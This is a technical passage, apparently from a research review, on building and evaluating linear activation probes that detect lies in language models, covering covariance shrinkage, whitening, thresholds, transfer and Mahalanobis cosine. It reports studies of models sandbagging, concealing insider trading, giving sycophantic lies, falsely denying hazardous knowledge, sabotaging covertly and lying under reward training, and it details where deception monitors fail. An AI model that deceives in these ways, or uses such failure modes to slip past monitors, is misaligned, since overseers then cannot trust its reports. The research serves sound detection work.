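Half shrinkage keeps most of the benefit and avoids some of the harm. In this example Σ is known exactly, so shrinkage can only reduce accuracy on data like the training data. When Σ is estimated, shrinkage often improves accuracy on such data too.

This is part of the same path that Fel and colleagues follow when they maximise R² · V^γ, a method that statisticians call continuum regression. Setting the derivative to zero for a direction v of length one gives, for γ below 1,

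v ∝ (Σ_tot + [γ / (1 − γ)]·V·I)⁻¹ δ.

That is a whitened direction with shrinkage, and the shrinkage increases as γ rises. In the example, 50% shrinkage corresponds to a γ of about 0.6. Full shrinkage gives δ, which corresponds to γ = 1, so shrinkage can't reproduce the small gain that Fel and colleagues found near γ = 1.5.

Choosing how much to shrink is harder. The standard method, by Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf, has a formula for the α that minimises the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. It needs no tuning, but a more accurate matrix does not always give a better probe. *Cross-validation based Nonlinear Shrinkage* (2016) reports that Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage leaves large relative errors in the low-variance directions, and is optimal for discriminant analysis only if the class information lies in the high-variance ones. Ying and colleagues found that the information separating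 true from false statements lies in the low-variance directions.

A single dominant direction makes this worse. *Compression Hacking* (2025) points out that in language models the largest variance can largely determine m. For example, if one of 1,000 dimensions has a variance of 1,000 and the rest have variances of 0.1 or less, the average is about 1. Shrinking by only 10% then raises a variance of 0.01 to about 0.11 and one of 0.1 to about 0.19, so a tenfold difference in how the probe should weight two low-variance directions falls to less than twofold. The dominant direction's variance falls by only about 10%.

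Nonlinear shrinkage adjusts each variance separately instead of moving them all by the same rule. *Regularization in High-Dimensional Regression and Classification via Random Matrix Theory* (2020) shows that combining it with a ridge (a constant added to every variance) is close to optimal for high-dimensional discriminant analysis. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) uses a simpler method for its truthfulness data, shrinking the covariance towards its diagonal, which weakens the correlations but keeps each coordinate's variance.

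### Pseudo-inverses, principal components and standardisation

When a matrix has no inverse, software often substitutes the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero variances and ignores the directions with zero variance. This is risky for a probe. Suppose a tiny sample from the example has the right means, but its deviations all fall along (1, 1), so the estimated Σ is [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. Its pseudo-inverse turns δ into a multiple of (1, 1), with an AUROC of 0.67. The total covariance from the same sample has an ordinary inverse and gives (1, −1), with an AUROC of 0.84. The two directions should be the same, but here they are at right angles. The same happens whenever there are fewer examples than dimensions and δ lies partly outside the directions in which the sample varies within classes. The within-class pseudo-inverse then uses only the part of δ inside those directions, and the total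 pseudo-inverse uses only the part outside them.

Qu found an extreme case in a family of discriminant methods that use similarities between examples instead of raw coordinates. In these methods, the pseudo-inverse deletes exactly the subspace that contains all the information about differences between classes. One method ended up ranking directions by a matrix of zeros, so its output depended on rounding errors. Its accuracy changed by up to 57 percentage points when Qu ran the same code with a different number of processor threads. Adding a small ridge fixed this.

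Another remedy is to project the activations onto their leading principal components, the directions of highest variance, and whiten only those. That discards the badly measured directions, along with any signal they contain. In the two-dimensional example, the leading component alone has an AUROC of 0.63, while the one that this method would throw away has 0.92. (Selecting components by how well they separate the classes, as some deception probes do, is a different procedure.)

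Standardising each coordinate means keeping only the diagonal of Σ. The weight on coordinate i becomes δᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is its variance. With 8,192 coordinates, there are 8,192 variances to estimate instead of the 33.6 million distinct entries of Σ, and a few hundred examples are enough to estimate them reasonably well. The method helps when some coordinates are much noisier than others, but it ignores correlations, so it gives the same direction as δ in the example.

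### Two experiments with real models

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, directly measured how much estimating a covariance hurts performance. Using three datasets, they trained a logistic-regression probe at every layer of six language models to predict whether a statement was true. Each statement therefore had one score per layer, or 28 to 64 scores depending on the model. They combined these scores either by taking a plain average or by projecting them onto the whitened direction, which they computed from the scores' means and within-class covariance.

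To see the effect of sample size, they re-estimated the whitened direction from as little as one sixteenth of the training data, while leaving the probes alone. They also tried shrinkage in steps of 5%. The table gives the AUROC relative to the plain average, in percentage points, across the 18 combinations of model and dataset:

| | All training data | One sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
| Whitened, no shrinkage | −0.72 to +0.56 | −9.23 to −0.16 |
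| Whitened, best shrinkage | +0.04 to +0.79 | +0.01 to +0.58 |
| Median of the best α | 0.50 | 0.90 |

With little data, whitening without shrinkage hurt performance every time. The largest loss was 9.23 points, for Qwen2.5-32B on the HELM dataset, and 85% shrinkage turned it into a gain of 0.08. Even these small gains are overstated, since Guo and colleagues picked the best α on the same held-out data they used for scoring. Whitening helped little because the layers' scores are largely redundant. The covariance matrix was also small, with at most 2,080 distinct entries. A probe on raw activations requires estimating far more entries, though whitening may also help it more.

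Qu's experiments show that whitening can help even with very few examples. Qu took embeddings, which are single vectors that summarise a text, from three models and used two to ten labelled texts per class. The experiments compared discriminant analysis using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage with a nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class with the closest mean. With two classes, this classifier scores texts along δ. On E5-Mistral, a 4,096-dimensional embedding model built from a language model, whitening did better in all 16 settings, by 7.1 percentage points on average. On BGE-large, which has 1,024 dimensions, it did worse in all 16.

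On Banking77, a set of banking queries with 77 classes, five examples per class gave the following accuracies:

| Embedding | Nearest centroid | Whitened with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| E5-Mistral | 60.2% | 76.0% |
| E5-Mistral, reduced to 1,024 dimensions | 63.3% | 75.4% |

The last row shows that the number of dimensions does not explain the difference between the two models. Qu suspects that distances in E5-Mistral's original coordinates are a poor guide to meaning, but did not measure this. The 77 classes also share one covariance matrix, so it is estimated from 385 examples, compared with 10 for a two-class probe with five examples per class.

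### Checking the estimate

The condition number, the largest variance divided by the smallest, is a quick first check. In the example it is 6.9, and 50% shrinkage reduces it to 2.2. It is infinite for an unshrunk matrix estimated from fewer examples than dimensions, although rounding errors may make the computer report a very large number instead. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so an inverse computed that way is of little use once the condition number reaches the tens of millions. Rerunning the code with a different number of threads, as Qu did, also reveals this problem. A modest condition number shows only that the inversion is numerically safe, and the matrix itself can still be wrong.

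Plotting held-out performance from α = 0 to α = 1 is more informative. Performance on the training data is useless for this. When Guo and colleagues reduced the amount of data, whitening's advantage in signal-to-noise ratio on the training set grew from 2–12% to 12–59%, while its held-out AUROC fell. α should be chosen using one set of held-out examples, and the result measured on another. If the curve is flat, there is little reason to whiten. If the probe will be used on a different kind of text from the training data, the held-out examples should also come from a different source.

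One can also split the labelled examples in half at random, compute δ and the whitened direction on each half, and repeat with new splits. If δ is similar in both halves but the whitened directions have a cosine near zero, most of the whitened direction is probably estimation error, and α should be larger. The cosine alone isn't enough to choose α, because two quite different weight vectors may produce almost identical scores. Correlating the two whitened directions' scores on a third set of examples shows whether the difference matters in practice.

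## Building a probe for truth or deception

To build a deception probe, researchers collect examples with and without deception, choose a layer and a set of tokens, fit a direction, set a threshold on the score, and test the probe on kinds of lies that were not in its training data. Covariance matters mainly when fitting the direction and somewhat when setting the threshold, but the choice of examples often matters more than covariance.

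### Collecting contrasting examples

The simplest training set is a list of true and false statements. Ying and colleagues built one covering five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. For most kinds, they had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write true claims and then falsify them in various ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or swapping a name, so that a probe could not rely on spotting one kind of edit. They then inserted each statement as Llama-3.3-70B's reply to a request for a fact.

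Ying and colleagues wanted lies told by the model itself, because a false statement written by somebody else isn't really the model's lie. They asked Llama each science or maths question twice, once plainly and once after a supposed expert had stated a preferred answer. Llama dropped its original answer for the expert's 8.5% of the time, and they counted these new answers as sycophantic lies. In the honest examples, the expert preferred the answer that Llama had already given.

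A third approach varies the instructions and keeps the statement the same. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) places simple facts after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be dishonest, then trains a logistic-regression probe to tell which instruction the model received. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method and explains why it drops the last five tokens of each statement. At "The blue whale is the...", the statement could still end with "largest" or "smallest", so the probe has to rely on the intention that the instruction created. The 2025 probe scored above 0.96 on concealed insider trading and on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in tests.

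### Choosing a layer and tokens

The best layer to probe depends on the type of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained probes at one fifth and two thirds of the depth of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested them on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies produced by language models. Moving to the deeper layer raised logistic regression's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 on lies about the model's own identity, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics, which the model answered wrongly under a harmful prompt.

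The hardest lies in the benchmark are false denials of knowledge, where a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question although it does. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that the benchmark's own probe scores 0.12 on these at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B, while a probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranks them well.

Probing too deep a layer is also risky, because late layers increasingly reflect what the model is about to output, whether or not it is true. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore choose the earliest layer where the probe's AUROC is at least 95% as far above 0.5 as the best layer's. Ying and colleagues tried every fifth layer of Llama's 80 and chose layer 33. They also averaged the activations over the reply, which worked better than using the last token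 or treating every token as a separate example.

### How much covariance each recipe uses

The mean difference uses no covariance, and linear discriminant analysis uses all of it. Logistic regression falls in between, depending on its penalty for large weights. Suppose the classes are balanced and the fit minimises the average logistic loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖². While the scores stay small, the loss is nearly quadratic in w, and setting its derivative to zero gives

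w ≈ (Σ_tot + 4λI)⁻¹δ.

The penalty acts like shrinkage, adding 4λ to the variance in every direction. A very large λ gives δ, and a very small one gives the whitened direction. In the two-dimensional example, λ = 0.75 gives (2, −0.57), the same direction as 50% shrinkage. This approximation fails when λ is very small and the training classes are perfectly separable, because the scores then grow large.

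Natarajan and colleagues standardise each coordinate before fitting, which makes every variance 1. This corrects for the coordinates' separate variances however large the penalty λ is, and a smaller λ also corrects for their correlations. They set λ to 1, but the same λ can produce very different corrections depending on whether the software averages or sums the loss over examples. If it averages the loss, λ = 1 adds 4 to each variance and largely suppresses the correction for correlations, whereas if it sums the loss over 400 examples, λ = 1 adds only 0.01.

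Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also use logistic regression, but treat each token as a separate training example. This multiplies the number of examples without adding much independent information, since tokens from one statement have related activations.

### Comparing the three estimators

Ying and colleagues compared all three on Llama-3.3-70B. They used logistic regression to shortlist five layers, then tried every combination of estimator and token choice at those layers. They judged probes by their average AUROC on kinds of truth other than the one in the training data. Logistic regression on averaged tokens scored highest, and they then picked a penalty of 10⁻⁴ from six values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁴.

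The comparison slightly favoured logistic regression, because logistic regression was used to choose the layers. The comparison also measured transfer only between sets of short statements in similar formats, which is about the easiest kind of transfer.

Mallen and colleagues set a harder test. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 tasks such as checking sums. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and, when it mentioned Bob, to make a systematic error, such as accepting a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions, then tested whether the probes could recover the right answers to Bob's hard ones.

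The score is the fraction of the gap between two baseline AUROCs that the probe recovers. The lower baseline is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the higher is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts.

| Models and prompts | Logistic regression | Mean difference | Linear discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, light fine-tuning | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
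| All but the largest, full fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B, one prompt template | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B, mixed templates | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B, mixed templates with a standard final question | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.48 |

The gap ran from an average AUROC of 0.53 to 0.87, so the first row corresponds to AUROCs of about 0.76, 0.76 and 0.73. The full covariance correction therefore lowered AUROC by about 0.03. Discriminant analysis was not the best method in any row, and on Mistral its score depended heavily on the prompt format, while the mean difference's score hardly changed. A badly estimated covariance matrix would explain this, since there were at most 4,000 training examples and Mistral's layers have 4,096 dimensions.

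The mean difference also did better than the other classifiers when moving from easy to hard questions, but not from Alice to Bob. Logistic regression reached 0.75 with a pair of activations for each question, one after each possible answer, and the mean difference reached 0.72 on the same pairs. Using pairs instead of single activations therefore improved each method by more than the difference between the two methods on single activations.

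Moustafa and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Liars' Bench. They trained their probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. On Mistral-Small, logistic regression averaged 0.47 and the mean difference 0.41. Nearly all of that gap came from the lies about identity, since both methods averaged about 0.37 on the other three datasets. On Gemma-2-27B, logistic regression averaged 0.49 and the mean difference 0.47.

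Comparing two probes that both score below chance gives little evidence about which estimator to use. Probes trained on part of each test dataset averaged 0.93 on Mistral-Small, though they used activations from a follow-up question. The information was available to a linear probe, but neither estimator recovered it from DolusChat.

### Setting a threshold

A working monitor needs a threshold, which Liars' Bench sets so that the probe flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. At a 1% false-positive rate, the whitened probe in the two-dimensional example detects only 37% of positives, despite its AUROC of 0.92, and the mean-difference probe detects only 18%.

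The threshold can also go out of date while the ranking stays perfect or nearly perfect. A probe that uses a coordinate to cancel noise is sensitive to shifts in that coordinate's average. Suppose a new kind of conversation raises the second coordinate by 4 in both classes. The whitened probe's AUROC is still 0.92, but every score falls by two standard deviations, so with the old threshold the probe detects only 1% of positives. The mean difference doesn't use the second coordinate, so it still detects 18%.

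Real probes have the same kind of trouble. The middle-layer probe ranked Llama's false denials of knowledge well but flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold. Al Zami and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each dataset, at which a detector flagged 1% of that dataset's honest answers. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

A classifier's default cut-off is no safer. At the shallower layer of Mistral-Small, logistic regression and the mean difference were about equally good at ranking the wrong answers to dangerous questions (0.64 and 0.62). At the default cut-off of 0.5, logistic regression flagged 96% of those answers and the mean difference flagged none.

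### Testing on other kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues' probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on, and transferred well among the five kinds of statement. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on a dataset with inverted expectations. A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each one as the best specialised probe.

So one direction can separate all these kinds of lie, even though a narrower probe failed to. But the combined training set included every kind of lie in the test, so the result does not show that a probe trained on many kinds would work on a new one.

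The results on the inverted dataset also depend partly on how a lie is defined. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects falsehoods, and Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies. A probe that had learned literal truth perfectly from these labels would score 0 on ordinary statements. The 0.28 mentioned earlier therefore doesn't simply mean that the probe detected nothing.

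Sycophantic lies are different, because probes detected them better in base models than in chat models. Probes trained on the ordinary statements, excluding the ethical ones, reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama's 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, moves sycophancy away from other falsehoods in activation space, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. In two Qwen models, probe directions showed the same separation only when the team raised the logistic penalty from 10⁻⁴ to 1. A conclusion about how a model represents truth can therefore depend on how strongly the probe corrects for covariance.

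Directions specific to one kind of truth worked better for changing answers than the most general direction. Ying and colleagues steered the 8-billion-parameter model on 1,024 factual questions and measured the gap in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong one. The specific directions increased this gap slightly, but the direction shared by all kinds of truth lowered it by 0.07. The shared direction made both answers more likely, but raised the log-probability of the wrong one more. The test contained only factual questions, which may have favoured the specific directions.

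Natarajan and colleagues asked whether a better prompt could produce a universal probe. They wrote pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets using Gemma 2 9B. The default instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best pair separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

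That last figure benefits from hindsight, because the winning probe was chosen using the test data. A fairer test used synthetic conversations in which the type of deception was known beforehand. The probe matched to that type beat the default in 12 of 16 cases but ranked in the top three in only eight. Probes trained on the test distribution reached 0.993 or more on nine of the ten datasets, far above even the hindsight figure.

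### Choosing principal components

If a probe transfers badly because it relies on the wrong directions, one remedy is to remove those directions before training. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on role-play scenarios and tested them on reports that conceal insider trading, confirmations of such reports, and sandbagging.

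They averaged the activations at layer 15 over each reply, standardised every coordinate, and computed the 100 leading principal components of the role-play data. All the probes were penalised logistic regressions. A probe trained on all the activations already scored 0.874 on the confirmations, so the other two tests were the informative ones.

To find out how much the right components could help, Yoo and Skapars added them one at a time, each time keeping the one that most improved the score on labelled target examples. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. On average, this search needed 15 components for the reports and 14 for sandbagging. The search gives an upper bound but isn't a practical method, because anyone with labelled target examples could train a probe on them directly.

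They then looked for a method that needed no target data. For each component, they gave a language model the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described how the two groups differed and rated how likely that difference was to carry over to other settings. Nineteen components got the highest observed rating in each of two runs.

| Probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
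|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen using target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target data, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Choosing components by their descriptions closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound on the reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. The 19 components with the highest variance did much worse on both. Choosing the components that the role-play probe weighted most was no better than using all the activations. Choosing those that a probe trained on the target data weighted most worked on the reports, but scored below chance on sandbagging once the weights came from role-play data.

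Whitening can't solve this problem. A whitened probe weights component i by vᵢᵀδ/λᵢ, and shrinkage only changes the denominator. Both vᵢᵀδ and λᵢ come from the role-play data, and two components with the same values get the same weight, even if one reflects deception and the other reflects the style of the role-play stories. The descriptions helped because they added information about what the components meant. This result comes from one model and one training set, so it is too early to say how often the approach will work.

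### When truth and the instructed answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which it is impossible to tell from the training data what a probe measures. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with a letter, and each prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1 so that the probe cannot read off a fixed answer token.

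In every conversation with an ally, the true bit and the answer that the task calls for are the same. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Any estimator receives a set of activations and a list of labels, and here the list is identical whichever of the two concepts the researcher has in mind. The class means, δ, Σ and every probe built from them are therefore identical too. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so for any probe

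AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted only to conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while a probe fitted to both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

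The second probe also had twice as many training examples, and it needed labelled examples of the model lying, which a real monitor may not have. The prompt states the secret bit outright, so the probe might just read a retained copy. Jayabahu tested a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In that version, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, so it was not reading a simple copy. However, that model lied to rivals only some of the time.

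As with other confounds, held-out data from the same source can't reveal aliasing. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen different instructions to deceive rivals. For one instruction, a probe fitted to it and a probe carried over from a reference instruction both classified held-out conversations with allies perfectly. On the same conversations with rivals, the fitted probe scored 0.080 and the carried-over probe scored 0.986.

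Instruction pairs have a milder version of the problem, since their label records which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. If a model never lies when told to be honest and lies 60% of the time when told to deceive, the label matches its behaviour in 80% of cases, so the probe can learn to detect either the instruction or the lying.

### Role-play

Personas complicate this further, because a model playing a flat-earther can follow its instructions fully while saying something false. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 replies from three language models, half of them in the voice of one of 15 personas, such as a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician or a Star Trek citizen. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say. Ying and colleagues' inverted dataset uses nearly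 the opposite rule, so no probe could do well on both by tracking literal truth.

Most existing probes initially appeared to work, but they could have succeeded by detecting which prompt was used, because every true reply followed the ordinary assistant prompt and every false one followed a persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed true and false replies after the same persona prompt. They also built a test in which the correct answer violates a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it, to check whether probes were detecting compliance rather than truth.

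All the probes in this table use logistic regression on Llama-3.3-70B:

| Training data | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, with negations | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
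| The same kind of statements, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last two rows nearly isolate the effect of the training data, since both probes read layer 20 at the marker that ends the reply. The new probe's training set adds statements about chemical symbols. It also adds questions such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, with an instruction to always answer "No", so the correct answer disobeys the instruction. The set includes both "Yes" and "No" replies to these questions, labelled by whether they are correct.

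This probe's training data contained the same conflict as the compliance test, so we would expect it to pass. Its results on the personas are stronger evidence, because its training data did not include them. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, a probe that reads the answer to "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar tests, but 0.171 when both replies followed the same persona prompt.

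Natarajan and colleagues found a related failure when they had a model play a Boeing spokesperson. The default probe flagged a truthful reply about software faults as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie. A probe trained with instructions about overt lying did not flag it. The default probe also flagged harmless fiction.

### More varied training data

Natarajan and colleagues measured how much the training data matters by fitting 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance on Gemma and 71.0% on Llama-3.3-70B, while the choice of facts accounted for 2.5% and 4.5%. All the probes used logistic regression, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the effect of changing the estimator, but the probes still differed widely.

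A method's advantage may come from broader training data rather than from its estimator. Al Zami and colleagues took the difference between the average activations of 12 deceptive personas and 13 honest ones. At the middle layer, this mean difference transferred better than logistic regression trained on a single dataset on three of four models. On Llama, logistic regression trained on all the other datasets together nearly matched the mean difference (0.915 against 0.917), excluding the false denials of knowledge.

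Even a varied set of personas can leave a confound. Of Llama's 139 lies about hazardous knowledge, 125 were denials of knowing the answer, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. When Al Zami and colleagues compared lies and honest denials with identical wording, the persona directions did little better than random directions on most models. They had more success with a direction computed by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated the identically worded replies on two models, and narrowly on a third.

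Training a probe on more kinds of lie doesn't always help. In Moustafa and colleagues' experiments, training on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations together was not the best choice for any test dataset, and at the shallower layer it was the worst on average. Those mixtures drew on only 1,000 examples from one source.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, worked at a much larger scale, using 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of falsehood. They balanced the labels exactly and controlled for transcript length. On a test of covert sabotage by AI agents, detection improved with more training data, and their strongest probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions.

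They also replaced the single linear direction with larger probes, including a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens. Another probe uses the covariance of activations across the tokens of one conversation as evidence of a falsehood. This use of covariance is different from whitening. In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, but only one was lying. The transformer probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995.

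## Predicting whether a probe will work on new data

Testing a probe on new kinds of lies shows whether it transfers, but not why. One way to find out why is to compare its weight vector with that of a probe trained on the new data. If the two vectors point in similar directions, the first probe should also work on the new data. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. It predicts transfer poorly unless it accounts for covariance.

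### Why ordinary cosine misleads

Ordinary cosine counts every direction equally, but a probe's weight on a direction affects its scores only if the activations vary along that direction. Suppose the two-dimensional example has a third coordinate, unrelated to everything else, with a variance of 0.0001. The probes (2, −1, 0) and (2, −1, 10) have a cosine of 0.22, or an angle of 77 degrees. Yet their scores have a correlation above 0.999 because the third coordinate varies so little, and both probes have an AUROC of 0.92.

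Lightly regularised probes can easily pick up accidental weights like that on thousands of low-variance directions. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of truth probes on Llama-3.3-70B. It could not distinguish pairs with good transfer, such as definitional to empirical truth (AUROC 0.99), from pairs with poor transfer, such as sycophantic lies to definitional truth (0.60).

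Two probes can also have the same cosine with the best probe and differ in quality. In the original two dimensions, δ = (2, 0) and the probe (3, −4) are both 26.6 degrees from the best probe, (2, −1), but their AUROCs are 0.84 and 0.77.

### Weighting by the covariance

The Mahalanobis cosine similarity of two probes u and v is

MCS(u, v) = uᵀΣ_tot v / (√(uᵀΣ_tot u) · √(vᵀΣ_tot v)),

where Σ_tot is the total covariance of the new data. To predict transfer, u is the probe under test and v is a reference probe trained on the new data.

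The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores. One can compute it by running both probes on the same examples, without building a covariance matrix.

The Mahalanobis cosine uses Σ, whereas Mahalanobis distance uses Σ⁻¹, because the cosine compares probes and the distance compares activations. Moving an activation one unit along a low-variance direction makes it quite unusual, so the distance should count that unit heavily. A probe's weight on the same direction hardly changes its score, so the cosine should give it little influence. Whitening replaces h with Σ_tot^(−1/2)h, so w must become Σ_tot^(1/2)w to keep the score wᵀh the same. The Mahalanobis cosine is the ordinary cosine between these transformed weights.

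Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest the measure may also help compare steering vectors. But a steering vector is a displacement, because it is added to the activations, so by the same argument Σ⁻¹ would be the natural choice.

### How well it predicts transfer

Ying and colleagues first tested the measure on pairs of truth and deception datasets. They trained a probe on one dataset, measured its AUROC on the other, and compared that AUROC with the similarity between the probe and one trained on the second dataset. A linear fit had an R² of 0.98 for Mahalanobis cosine and 0.56 for ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of data, including heavy-tailed and skewed distributions, R² was at least 0.957 for Mahalanobis cosine and at most 0.553 for ordinary cosine.

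Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte then extended the test to three models and 24 datasets, which covered truth, gender classification and general language tasks such as identifying sentiment or topic. They used half of each new dataset to train the reference probe and estimate the covariance, and the other half to measure AUROC.

| Model and task | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
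| Llama-3.3-70B, truth | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truth | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truth | 0.994 | 0.656 |

The first three rows use layer 33. At layers 20, 50 and 65, Mahalanobis cosine also had an R² above 0.96 on the truth datasets.

Correlations between coordinates were essential. Keeping only the diagonal of Σ_tot reduced R² on the general tasks from 0.936 to 0.002. Shrinking the covariance by the Ledoit–Wolf method made almost no difference. This makes sense because the similarity never inverts Σ_tot, so a small error in a tiny variance stays small.

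Inverting a covariance matrix is much riskier. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained logistic-regression probes to detect hallucinations, using three models and three datasets. Whitening the activations before training cut the average AUROC from 0.952 to 0.790. They attribute this drop to amplified noise in low-variance directions.

### Deriving the relation

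Let w be the probe under test and s its signal-to-noise ratio on the new data. The reference is the best linear probe for that data, w* = Σ⁻¹δ, whose signal-to-noise ratio is z = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). Σ and δ are both computed from the new data, and we assume the classes are balanced.

If the scores are Gaussian within each class, then as before

AUROC = Φ(s/√2).

To express the similarity in terms of s and z, write n² = wᵀΣw for the variance of the probe's scores within classes. The definition of s gives wᵀδ = sn. Substituting Σ_tot = Σ + ¼δδᵀ into the three parts of the similarity gives

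wᵀΣ_tot w* = sn(1 + z²/4),

wᵀΣ_tot w = n²(1 + s²/4),

w*ᵀΣ_tot w* = z²(1 + z²/4).

Dividing the first by the square roots of the other two leaves

MCS = (s/z) · √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)).

This step needs only means and covariances, so it holds even if the scores aren't Gaussian.

In the two-dimensional example, δ has s = √2 and the filter (2, −1) has z = 2, so the formula gives a Mahalanobis cosine of (√2/2) · √(2/1.5) = 0.816. The direct calculation agrees. Σ_tot(2, −1) = (4, 0), so the numerator is 8, and the two score variances are 12 and 8, which gives 8/√96 = 0.816. The probe (3, −4) has the same ordinary cosine with the filter as δ does, but its Mahalanobis cosine with the filter is only 0.647.

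The formula also works when the covariance changes. If the correlation between the coordinates changes sign, the best probe becomes (2, 1). The old filter's similarity to this probe is 0.577 and δ's is 0.816, consistent with their AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.84.

As z becomes large, the similarity approaches

s / √(4 + s²).

Both this and the AUROC are S-shaped functions of s. They rise steeply near s = 0 and level off at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The last column below uses the line with the slope at the centre, 1/√π, or about 0.564:

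| s | AUROC | Similarity, large z | 0.5 + 0.564 × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.05 |

The line fits well until the AUROC gets close to 1, where the AUROC levels off while the similarity keeps rising. Negative values of s mirror the positive ones, so s also predicts when a probe will rank examples backwards. For example, an AUROC of 0.28 corresponds to a similarity of about −0.38.

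In the limiting formula, s/√(4 + s²) is the correlation between a probe's scores and the true labels. More generally, the Mahalanobis cosine is the tested probe's correlation divided by the reference's. In the example, that is 0.577/0.707, or 0.816.

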